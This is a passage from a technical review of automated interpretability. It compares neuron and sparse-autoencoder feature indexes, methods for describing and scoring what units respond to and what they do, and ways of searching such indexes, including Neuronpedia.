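It may also be possible to train more stable dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates, and used the features that recurred most often as the starting point for a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method made separate runs more similar in a test with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. It also warns that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable because its runs shared their starting weights. Shared starting weights can make runs agree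 even if their features don't reflect anything fixed in the network.

### The effect of the autoencoder's training data

An index of SAE features depends on two collections of text. The autoencoder's training data affect which features exist, and the probe dataset affects their descriptions, as it does for neurons.

In a 2024 interim report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues showed that an autoencoder's features depend heavily on its training data. Other researchers had found a direction in the activations of chat models that is closely tied to refusing harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders for a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, on the Pile, but could not express this direction as a sum of a few meaningful features. The feature most related to refusal was coarse and steered the model less well than the original direction. They then trained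 a new autoencoder on chat data, which reconstructed the direction better.

In an index based on the first autoencoder, a search for refusal would have returned a poor feature or none. Running more chat texts through the subject model afterwards wouldn't have helped, because a larger probe dataset can only improve the descriptions of features already in the dictionary. The report covers one small model and one concept, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

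Training the autoencoder on text written by the subject model may be a better remedy than adding more varied text. Cho and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, report that this makes features more stable across seeds. They argue that outside text can be partly unlike anything the subject model has learned to handle. Using the model's own text might also make the features more relevant to its usual behaviour, but someone investigating rare behaviour would need to make sure that the generated text contains it.

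### Neurons or SAE features

The strongest argument for indexing neurons is that the network determines them. Everyone who downloads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the same neurons, and an address like L23/N8079- always refers to the same one, so researchers can improve a neuron's description without restarting the index. A dictionary, by contrast, has no natural size limit, and retraining it with another seed changes what every feature number refers to.

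Neurons also leave nothing out of the MLP's calculation, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes how to insert autoencoders into Gemma-2-2B without changing its outputs. At each layer, the researchers had to add an *error term*, the difference between the real activations and the reconstruction:

$$x=\text{decode}(a)+e$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $a$ contains the feature activations. The index has entries for the features in $a$ but none for $e$, although the model may depend on it. Barez and colleagues describe an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced all the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the autoencoder that calculate the MLPs' outputs from sparse features. Without corrections like $e$, the altered model's top next-word prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

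Choi and colleagues chose neurons for Transluce's index partly because good descriptions of neurons were already useful without training autoencoders. They also see a possible advantage in polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts. If a "bible" neuron is active on an unrelated text because several concepts share it, the overlap might cause an error in the model's answer. An autoencoder that separates the concepts could make the error harder to trace.

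In a test with singular and plural verbs, Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons, which is evidence against the common objection that any one behaviour involves too many neurons to follow. They conclude that MLP neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as SAE features do.

Another advantage of SAE features is that they aren't limited to the MLPs, as a neuron index is. Researchers can also train autoencoders on the residual stream or the output of an attention block, where single positions may have no special status. The refusal case is also limited evidence in favour of neurons, because the refusal direction combines many positions and an index of single neurons would have had no entry for it either.

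SAE features may also be easier to describe with a single phrase. In every layer that Kopf and colleagues tested, the five descriptions per unit were most similar to one another for Gemma 2's SAE features. But descriptions predicted the activity of neurons better than that of SAE features, which Kopf and colleagues take as further evidence against the idea that autoencoders make models easier to interpret.

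That conclusion is premature. They tested neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama but SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, so the models differed as well as the units. Their test also seems unsuited to units that are rarely active. Their printed formula counts a written text as a success only if it activates the unit more than the random text does, so a tie counts as a failure. Ties are very rare for neurons, but an SAE feature is often exactly zero on both texts. Suppose half of the written texts activate a feature and no random text does. The printed formula gives 0.50, which looks like guessing, while the usual calculation counts each tie as half a success and gives 0.75. If their code follows the printed formula, this could explain some of the low scores for SAE features, including the average of 0.43 for Gemma 2.

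A fair comparison would describe neurons and SAE features from the same layer of the same model, using the same texts, and score both on a random sample of ordinary text. Until someone does this, the choice depends mostly on what the index is for. Neurons suit a permanent public reference because other people can check and correct its entries without a particular autoencoder. SAE features may be better for finding a concept that no single neuron represents, if the autoencoder's training data included that concept.

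## What a unit responds to and what it does to the output

The descriptions in an index usually cover only the inputs that activate a unit. Such a description can be correct and still not explain what the unit does. OpenAI's neuron that is active on full stops, for example, might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. A researcher could compare these possibilities by setting the neuron's activation to zero and letting the model continue the text. If the neuron prompts capitals, the next word should begin with a small letter more often. If it helps count sentences, the next word might not change, and the model would make mistakes only when it needed the count. OpenAI acknowledged that its 2023 procedure described neurons only in terms of the input text and left out their effects on the rest of the network.

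### Turning descriptions into testable claims

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, both as accounts of what activates a neuron and as accounts of what it does. To turn each description into a claim that could be false, they treated it as a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and phrases such as "the year before 2002". The claim is that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no others.

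Vague wording made the descriptions difficult to test. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and one that refers to "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether all Italian food counts. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests. They suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language than in English.

Researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the top 0.6% of the index, the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one, then checked how many activated the neuron. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge how many fit the description.

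The descriptions averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the real ones contain some information. But about a third of the phrases they cover leave the neuron inactive, and they miss half of the phrases that activate it. Within this group, F1 correlated at −0.1 with OpenAI's own score. A weak correlation is partly expected because all the neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1. The test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that these descriptions accounted for the strongest activations.

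Some of the errors suggest what a better description would be. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and when it failed to respond to a day, "on" was missing. Another neuron's description was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues replaced the relevant words with their opposites, such as "negligible" with "drastic" in a sentence about the pandemic's effect on the economy, the neuron stayed about as active. It apparently responds to the size of a change, whether small or large. In a manual check of 100 descriptions that missed activating phrases, at least six had missed opposites. Most of the others had missed a separate, coherent concept, as expected with polysemantic neurons.

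### Swapping activations between prompts

The second test checks whether a neuron carries the described concept to the output. It needs a task that the model always gets right, such as naming the year after a given one:

1. Run the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

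The share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes in the predicted way is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Since a single neuron may carry only part of a concept, Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons. They chose six common concepts (numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals), which together cover about 80,000 descriptions, or 27% of the index. For each concept they wrote two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and ran 256 pairs of prompts per task. They swapped a growing share of the neurons, which they selected in three different ways:

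- at random;
- by description, starting with the neurons that had the highest-scoring descriptions of the concept;
- by measured activation, starting with neurons that were highly active on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and less active on other tokens.

On most tasks, selecting neurons by description worked about as well as selecting them at random. The only exception was numbers, where selecting by description was better than random but much worse than selecting by measured activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

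The method that worked best also used only what activates the neurons. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4's descriptions had lost information that the activations contained, not that activations are uninformative about effects. The comparison somewhat favoured measured activations, though, because they came from the test prompts themselves.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This doesn't hold for all models and interventions, since Arora and colleagues changed Llama's answer from "Austin" to "Texas" by rescaling one neuron.

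These results apply to descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for a model that was already old. Nobody seems to have repeated both tests on newer descriptions, but later studies have tested some of the same things. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined Transluce's descriptions for 1,000 random neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores did only marginally better than average on two other input-based measures, and had worse purity. High simulation scores therefore seem to be weak evidence of accuracy for newer descriptions too.

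### Reading the effect from the output weights

Another option is to describe a unit's effect directly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes words about war. It takes both facts to suggest that the unit helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

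One of their methods starts with the list of promoted tokens that some index entries already include:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here $v$ is the direction the unit adds to the model's activations (a column of $W_2$ for a neuron, or of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for an SAE feature). LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its final matrix $W_U$, and $w$ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, and asked it for a description. LayerNorm brings long and short directions to a similar size, so the numbers show which tokens a unit promotes but not how strongly it affects the model.

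A unit's list of top tokens can mislead if later layers transform the unit's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose top tokens are all forms of "primary". When the feature is strongly amplified after the words "She saw a", the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The list accurately shows what activates the feature, but not what the model writes. By contrast, the top tokens of a feature in layer 22 are forms of "hair", and amplifying it moderately produces a sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

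Arad and colleagues use two scores to distinguish such cases. The *input score* is the share of a feature's top activating tokens that are also among its 20 most promoted tokens. The *output score* measures how far amplifying the feature raises the probability of a promoted token after a neutral opening, "In my experience,". It is the change in

$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked promoted token, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature scores 0 and 0.81.

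Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between had low scores on both. A list of promoted tokens is therefore better evidence of a feature's effect in later layers than in earlier ones.

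Output scores also help with *steering*, which means changing activations to influence what a model writes. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.29 without a filter and 0.55 when Arad and colleagues kept only those with output scores of at least 0.1. In layer 31, the filter raised the score from 0.39 to 0.47. The researchers describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but on AxBench this is true only compared with the lower scores that the benchmark's makers had published for SAE features. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored over 1.07 in both layers.

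### Combining input and output evidence

A second method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues includes the effects of later layers. They run 32 random excerpts through the model, set the unit's activation to a high value, and calculate the average change in the model's score for each possible next token. The explainer then describes the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. For the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, either method takes less than 1% of the computation needed to describe top activating examples.

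The methods were compared by testing each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the subject model continued three neutral openings, such as "I think", with the unit held at four different activations. GPT-4o mini then chose which of three sets of texts matched the description, with the other two sets coming from randomly chosen units, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

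For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on top examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for descriptions based on output weights and 55% for those based on changed activations. Transluce's descriptions passed the input test for 90% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they also did worse than output-based descriptions on the output test. This comparison is the closest there is to a repeat of the intervention test on newer descriptions.

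The pattern is less clear for some other SAE features in the study. Each table cell gives the percentage that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The margins of error are at most three percentage points.

| Evidence given to the explainer | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | GPT-2 Small, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 56 / 50 | 44 / 44 | 40 / 34 |
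| Output weights | 20 / 48 | 24 / 43 | 6 / 38 |
| Changed activations | 25 / 53 | 25 / 43 | 6 / 37 |
| Top examples and changed activations | 66 / 49 | 59 / 47 | 51 / 40 |

Output-based descriptions did much worse on the input test here, and their advantage on the output test was small or absent. Combining both kinds of evidence helped mainly on the input test, adding 10 to 15 points. Some of this gain may arise because the test uses only the highest activation in each sentence, so a description that suggests more words has more chances to include one that activates the unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect something similar, since their longer descriptions did better on the input test and their shorter ones did better on the output test.

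They also read two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma 2 features, one based on top examples and the other on output weights. They used only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they captured different parts of a fuller meaning, and for another 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the other. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear connection. One feature's top examples suggested notable places, organizations and events, while its output weights suggested self-reflection and purpose.

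Output weights can help find inputs that activate seemingly dead units. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia had classified as dead, and tried about 1,600 prompts on each, based on the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Neuronpedia had sampled only about 3.2 million tokens, so many of these features may have been rarely active rather than dead. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token, so they show that a feature can be activated but give little evidence of what it responds to in ordinary text.

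### Scoring a description of an effect

Paulo and colleagues use the term *output feature* for a feature whose effect on the output is easy to describe. Their example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern of their own, and its detection score is 0.6, not far above guessing. In these texts, the next word is likely to concern reputation. An explainer given only the texts would have to predict that word, much as the subject model does, to find the pattern.

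To score descriptions of effects, Paulo and colleagues introduced *intervention scoring*. They let the subject model continue a prompt once normally, producing text $g$, and once with the feature amplified, producing text $i$. A scorer reads each text and calculates the probability of the description $z$ as an account of what the text contains more of than usual. The score is the average difference over many prompts:

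$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid i)-\log p(z\mid g)\right]$$

If the amplified texts raised the probability of the description "reputation" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the score would be log 100, or about 4.6. A description that fits both texts equally well scores 0.

Each prompt ends at the first token on which the feature is active, so the intervention starts where the feature would normally have an effect. The explainer is given ten such prompts with the tokens whose probability rose most, and the score comes from 30 other prompts. At layer 32, these descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other features and of features from an untrained autoencoder. Scores were low in early layers and generally rose closer to the output.

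Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and the fuzzing scores of descriptions based on activating texts. Features that are hard to describe by their inputs therefore tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe. The correlation is weak and didn't appear in early layers or in layer 41, so a low fuzzing score alone is poor evidence of an output feature.

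Puri and colleagues measure something similar with a score they call *faithfulness*. They multiply a unit's activation by several factors and have a language model judge what share of the resulting texts contain the described concept. If $R_0$ is that share with the unit set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share for any factor, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

For example, if the concept appears in 10% of texts with the unit at zero and in 55% at the most effective setting, faithfulness is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. Because the score uses the best of several settings, chance or one unusually strong intervention can inflate it.

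### When an intervention is too strong

A common objection to these methods is that an extreme activation can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. At a high setting, the "hair" feature makes the model write "hair" over and over. A scorer could easily describe this output, but it says little about the feature's role in normal text. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by the *KL divergence* between the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, $P$, and with it, $P'$:

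$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P')=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

If a model is equally likely to continue with either of two words, an intervention that changes the probabilities to 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues adjusted each feature's activation until the average divergence was within about 10% of a target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used targets of 0.25 and 0.5. A target of 1 gave similar test results, but the texts became less coherent and no longer resembled what the model would plausibly write.

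Fixing the size of the output change prevents a unit from scoring well just because it was amplified more than the others, but it doesn't limit the change inside the network. Suppose a feature's activation never exceeds 30 in ordinary text but must be raised to 300 to reach the target. The output may then look normal even though the network is in a highly unusual state. This problem is worst for units with weak effects, because they need the largest increases. Even among features already selected for having a measurable effect, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7% in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% in layer 36 did not respond within the tested range.

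Researchers can avoid extreme values by using activations that occur naturally. Huang and colleagues took each replacement value from another prompt, although that value may still be unusual in combination with the network's other activations. Zero is also a naturally occurring value for an SAE feature, since most features are zero on most tokens. But setting a feature to zero can reveal an effect only where the feature would otherwise have been active.

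A careless intervention on an SAE feature can change more than that feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction also removes the error term, so the measured effect includes that loss. Paulo and colleagues added the error term back when they set features to zero. The survey also recommends making comparison edits of the same size and measuring unintended effects. It argues that even with these controls, an experiment shows what the edit does, but explaining how the unedited model works takes further evidence.

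Random units are a useful comparison because almost any large change affects the output. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested neurons whose activations help detect when a language model invents medical information. Changing these neurons affected the model's output only slightly more than changing random ones did, by 0.0042 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). The experiment changed neurons in only one layer at a time, so larger interventions might still work.

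More than one group of neurons can pass this comparison. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changed the answer to "Simba" and reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. When Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. The 18 film-related neurons matter for the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether fewer would have been enough, or whether a completely different group would have had the same effect.

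A unit's effect may also depend on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a feature's effects are across contexts. Without this measurement, an index that describes effects after only a few openings, such as "I think", could be misleading, as descriptions of inputs from a single dataset can be. For instance, the unit that promotes words about war might have a different effect in a text about medicine.

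## Searching an index

Even a small language model has too many units for anyone to read an index from start to finish, so users need a way to find the entries relevant to their question. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes finding a concept that fits a given feature from finding the features that fit a given concept. Writing descriptions is the first task and searching is the second. Accurate descriptions help with searching, but the right entry also has to rank above all the others.

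### Searching the descriptions

The simplest query is a word or phrase. Neuronpedia searches by meaning, because matching exact words would miss descriptions that use a synonym. According to its technical guide, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the site uses an OpenAI model to convert the query into an embedding of 256 numbers, then looks for descriptions with similar embeddings. A search for "cat" therefore also returns "feline", "tabby" and "animal". The drawback is that some results are too broad, such as a unit that responds to animals in general.

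This kind of search doesn't run the subject model, so it depends only on the text in the entry. Feature 9 of one autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has the note "No Explanations Found" on Neuronpedia, so no query can find it by description. Even a unit with a description may be hard to find. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a page about one way of writing descriptions, lists a Gemma 2 2B feature that Gemini 2.0 Flash described as "con" and GPT-4.1 nano described as "science/tech". A search for science would probably find the feature under the second description but not the first.

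A wrong description also makes a neuron appear in unrelated searches. Choi and colleagues show five candidate descriptions for a Llama neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "stab" in several languages. One candidate refers to stability and reliability. It scored 0.08, compared with 0.86 for the one about word fragments, so Transluce's selection would reject it. An index that kept it would return this neuron in searches for reliability.

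### Running a passage

Users can also supply a passage and ask which units it activates. Neuronpedia runs the text through the subject model and ranks SAE features by their highest activation. Users can restrict the results to certain layers, or select tokens and rank features by their total activation on them. The site's example is a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Selecting the title brings up a feature that activates on the word "Great", which is correct but won't help someone who wants features related to literature.

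Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, introduced a version of the search that lists the top features for each token. For a text about the Magna Carta, the most frequent feature was active on 14 tokens, and its description was about historical references. Users can hide features that are active on too much text and ignore the marker at the start of a text, where activations are sometimes high enough to obscure all other results. The search covers only one autoencoder at a time, so users have to choose a layer.

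The choice of layer can matter a lot. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) lists the features that occurred most often for inputs in the category "dolphin". In layer 10, the top feature occurred 88 times out of 100, and its description was about underwater animals and marine research. In layer 0, the top feature occurred 30 times, and its description was about cooking recipes and server deployment.

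Lin also used the token search to address feature absorption, where a general feature stays inactive on some words that fit its description. He entered several words starting with "z" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. He had to raise the limit on how often a feature may be active, because a general "starts with z" feature is active more often than one for "zebra". The feature he found was also active on all 427 words starting with "z" in a Scrabble list. Lin reports no test on other words, so this result doesn't rule out a feature for any word that contains a "z".

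A passage about a concept also activates units that have nothing to do with it, and comparing it with other passages helps to remove them. Baker applies this idea to an image generator. For each SAE feature $i$, the method calculates

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(\text{concept})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{concept})}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{others})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{others})}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean activation, counting only the part of each picture that shows the object. Suppose one feature accounts for 3% of all activation on horses and 0.5% on other objects. Its score is 0.025. A feature that accounts for 5% on every object scores 0, although it is more active on horses.

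The method then looks for the smallest group of top-ranked features, up to 64, that lets a simple classifier tell the object from its background. The classifier must reach at least 95% of the accuracy it gets with all the features. Baker argues that the real test of such a group is whether suppressing it removes the object from generated pictures and adding it makes the object appear. This search doesn't need descriptions, so bad descriptions can't affect its results, but every new concept requires a new set of labelled pictures.

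### Promoted tokens, similar units and clusters

A user who wants to know which units make a model output a certain word can search by promoted token. The search calculates each unit's logit lens value for that token and sorts the units by it. It requires no text, so the results can include units that were inactive throughout the probe dataset. Like the lists of promoted tokens in the index entries, it is less reliable for early layers.

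Descriptions can also draw on the tokens a feature promotes. The method behind the "con" example gives the explainer the ten tokens that a feature promotes most. For a GPT-2 Small feature whose printed excerpt is about a man walking out of a branch of something, OpenAI's o3 noted that the promoted tokens were mostly photography terms and suggested photo captions. A search for photography could find this feature, even though the excerpt doesn't mention it.

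After finding one relevant unit, a user can look for similar ones. Feature pages on Neuronpedia list the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to that of the feature shown. A user who has found the feature for words beginning with "sta" could use this list to discover that "state" has its own feature. Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, *SAE Features*, also mentions a list of correlated neurons.

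Unlike all these methods, browsing doesn't require the user to know what to look for. For GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues converted each description into an embedding, grouped similar embeddings and had GPT-4 name the groups. Neuronpedia used UMAP, which arranges points on a flat map so that similar ones tend to be close together. Both approaches group units by their descriptions, so a unit with a wrong description ends up in the wrong place. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, which presents the maps, calls the automatic descriptions "not currently amazing".

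### Neuronpedia in late 2026

Neuronpedia began as a game in which players described neurons. It collected over 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, its creator, the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, turned it into a research platform for SAE features. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, counting chat versions separately. They range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and include many of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models. Users can search over 50 million SAE features and other directions, and the site holds more than five terabytes of data. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also mentions 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models, with descriptions from community researchers.

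Fifty million is a small number for so many models, given that Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet alone had 34 million features.

Most of the data come from outside contributors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, and individual researchers such as David Chanin and Joseph Bloom. Contributors can generate entries with shared software and then ask the site's staff to upload them. The example in the technical guide uses 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would activate about three times in that sample.

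Search functions vary between collections. Neuronpedia's page for *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, an EleutherAI collection, lets users search the descriptions but not run a passage through the model. Running a passage requires a separate server for each model, while searching descriptions requires only the stored entries and an embedding of the query. Collections also use different autoencoders, probe datasets and explainers, so the order of results from several collections may partly reflect how each contributor wrote the descriptions.

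### Searching an image model

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, search the neurons of image models without writing descriptions first. They use CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and text into embeddings that can be compared with each other:

1. Collect the images that activate a neuron most (30 were enough in their ImageNet experiments), and crop each to the part that matters.
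2. Convert the crops into CLIP embeddings and average them to get one embedding, $\vartheta$, for the neuron.
3. Convert the query, which can be text or a picture, into an embedding $q$.
4. Rank the neurons by $s(q,\vartheta)-s(q_0,\vartheta)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $q_0$ is the embedding of an empty query.

Subtracting the second term keeps a neuron from ranking high just because its embedding is similar to almost any query.

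They tried this on a network trained to recognise the categories of ImageNet. The top results for "person" included a neuron for hijabs and one for dark skin. The network also uses the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, which Dreyer and colleagues flag as a possible fairness problem. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over images. Earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance. Fraunhofer HHI, where the researchers work, has put a demonstration online.

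Averaging makes neurons with several meanings harder to find. If half of a neuron's crops show one thing and half show another, and the two have perpendicular embeddings of equal length, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. A neuron that responds to just one of them would rank higher in a search for it. This may affect neuron 179 in the network's third layer, which Dreyer and colleagues describe in one place as responding to long-furred animals on grass and in another as responding to Indian people. Either the neuron has both meanings or one of the descriptions has the wrong neuron number.

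Similar embeddings also don't imply similar roles. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish look alike but may serve very different purposes in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

### Finding and editing groups of neurons

Transluce built its database for an interface that helps users investigate a model's behaviour by showing which neurons influenced it. Users can search the neurons' descriptions to find related ones, group them and edit the whole group at once, for instance all the neurons connected with a misleading cue in the prompt. Starting from a particular output narrows the search because it excludes neurons that had no influence on that output, even if their descriptions match.

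Huang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL showed that the descriptions are less reliable for choosing which neurons to edit. Users therefore need to check what an edit does and compare its effect with that of the same edit to random neurons.

### A catalogue of findings about models

*Modelpedia* (2026) has a similar name to Neuronpedia but contains claims from published papers about whole models. The prototype has 1,026 findings from papers accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. An entry links the claim to the model, dataset, method and source paper, and gives the type of evidence:

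- *Observational*: someone describes a pattern without measuring it against a reference.
- *Correlational*: someone measures a quantity and compares it across models, layers or conditions, without changing anything inside the model.
- *Interventional*: someone changes something inside the model and the output changes significantly.

One entry describes a case where CLIP seemed to match the word "doll" in a caption with the printed word "dollar" in an image. *Modelpedia* classifies it as observational and warns that this single example doesn't show that printed text generally drives CLIP's matches.

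An index of neurons could use the same labels for its evidence. A list of top activating examples is observational, and a description with a simulation score is correlational. Rescaling the Llama neuron that helps name state capitals was an intervention. Users who want to edit units could then search for those already tested by intervention.

Most of the findings are correlational, and almost none of those about models with secret weights are interventional. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the labels and summaries. A second model, Claude Opus 5, confirmed every finding but disagreed about the key measurement in around 20% of entries. Neither model checked whether the original papers were right, and inclusion in the catalogue doesn't imply that they are.

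### False matches in a large index

Nobody seems to have measured how often a search of neuron descriptions returns the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports the closest figure, which is for finding similar images. With the BiomedParse model, searching by an image's five most active SAE features achieved 97.7% of the retrieval quality of the full embedding. This shows that the features retain what is in the image, but not that a text query will find the right feature.

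In an invented example, ten units in an index are relevant to a query, and six of them have correct descriptions. The search returns those six and misses the other four. It also returns one in every 10,000 irrelevant entries by mistake, so a larger index produces more false matches.

| | 1 million entries | 10 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant units returned | 6 | 6 |
| Irrelevant units returned | about 100 | about 1,000 |
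| Share of results that are relevant | 5.7% | 0.6% |

Recall is 60% in both cases, but in the larger index the user has to look through ten times as many false matches to find the same six units. For half the results to be relevant, the false match rate in the larger index would have to fall to about one in 1.7 million.

The example assumes that the false match rate stays the same and, more importantly, that the number of relevant units stays at ten. If that number rose to 100 in the larger index, and 60 of them had correct descriptions, the share of relevant results would still be 5.7%. Larger dictionaries split some features into narrower ones, so the number of relevant units will probably rise for many concepts. But it may not rise for a rare concept that already has its own feature, or when the index grows because someone adds a model that the user isn't interested in.

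Ranking helps because users read from the top. If a correct entry matches the query better than 95% of the false matches do, about five false matches will rank above it in the smaller index and about 50 in the larger one, where the user may stop reading before reaching it.

A second check can remove most of the false matches. The user, or a program, can run a few passages about the concept and a few about other things through the model, and keep only the units that respond to the first group. If this removes 99% of the false matches and none of the correct ones, six relevant units and about ten irrelevant ones remain from the search of the larger index. The check can't recover the four units with wrong descriptions, because the search never returned them. To find them, the user would have to run the passages first and look at every unit that responds.

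### When a search finds nothing

Some searches always return the closest entries, however poor the match. In the study of medical images, a language model chose features to match a request for CT scans of the abdomen. BiomedParse's autoencoder had no feature specific to abdominal CT, so the language model picked features that mixed CT with MRI, and the search returned images of the chest.

A network may represent a concept even if a search for it returns nothing relevant. The unit that represents it may have a wrong description or none, or may not have activated on the probe dataset. The concept may depend on a combination of units, or on a part of the network that the index doesn't cover. An autoencoder may have no feature for it, as with refusal. The search may also be misconfigured. According to Neuronpedia's technical guide, a self-hosted copy of the site returns no results for any search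 of the descriptions unless it has a key for OpenAI's embedding service.

An empty result is stronger evidence of absence when one would expect many relevant units. If each unit has a 60% chance of a correct description, and errors are independent, the chance of missing all of them is 40% for one unit, 6% for three and 0.01% for ten. But errors are unlikely to be independent when the same explainer wrote all the descriptions from the same dataset. If that dataset has no tenancy contracts, the index can miss every unit that responds to them.

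Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron that matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and concluded that no neuron in the network encodes them. They may be right, but their search doesn't establish this, because the images they used may contain too few of these cattle, or CLIP may not distinguish the breeds well enough.

Training a classifier on all the activations in a layer is a better test, because it doesn't depend on descriptions or single units. If the classifier can tell Angus from Hereford cattle in new pictures, the layer contains the information even if no unit matches either name. If it can't, the information may still be in another layer, or in a form this kind of classifier can't use.

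## Cost and description quality as networks grow

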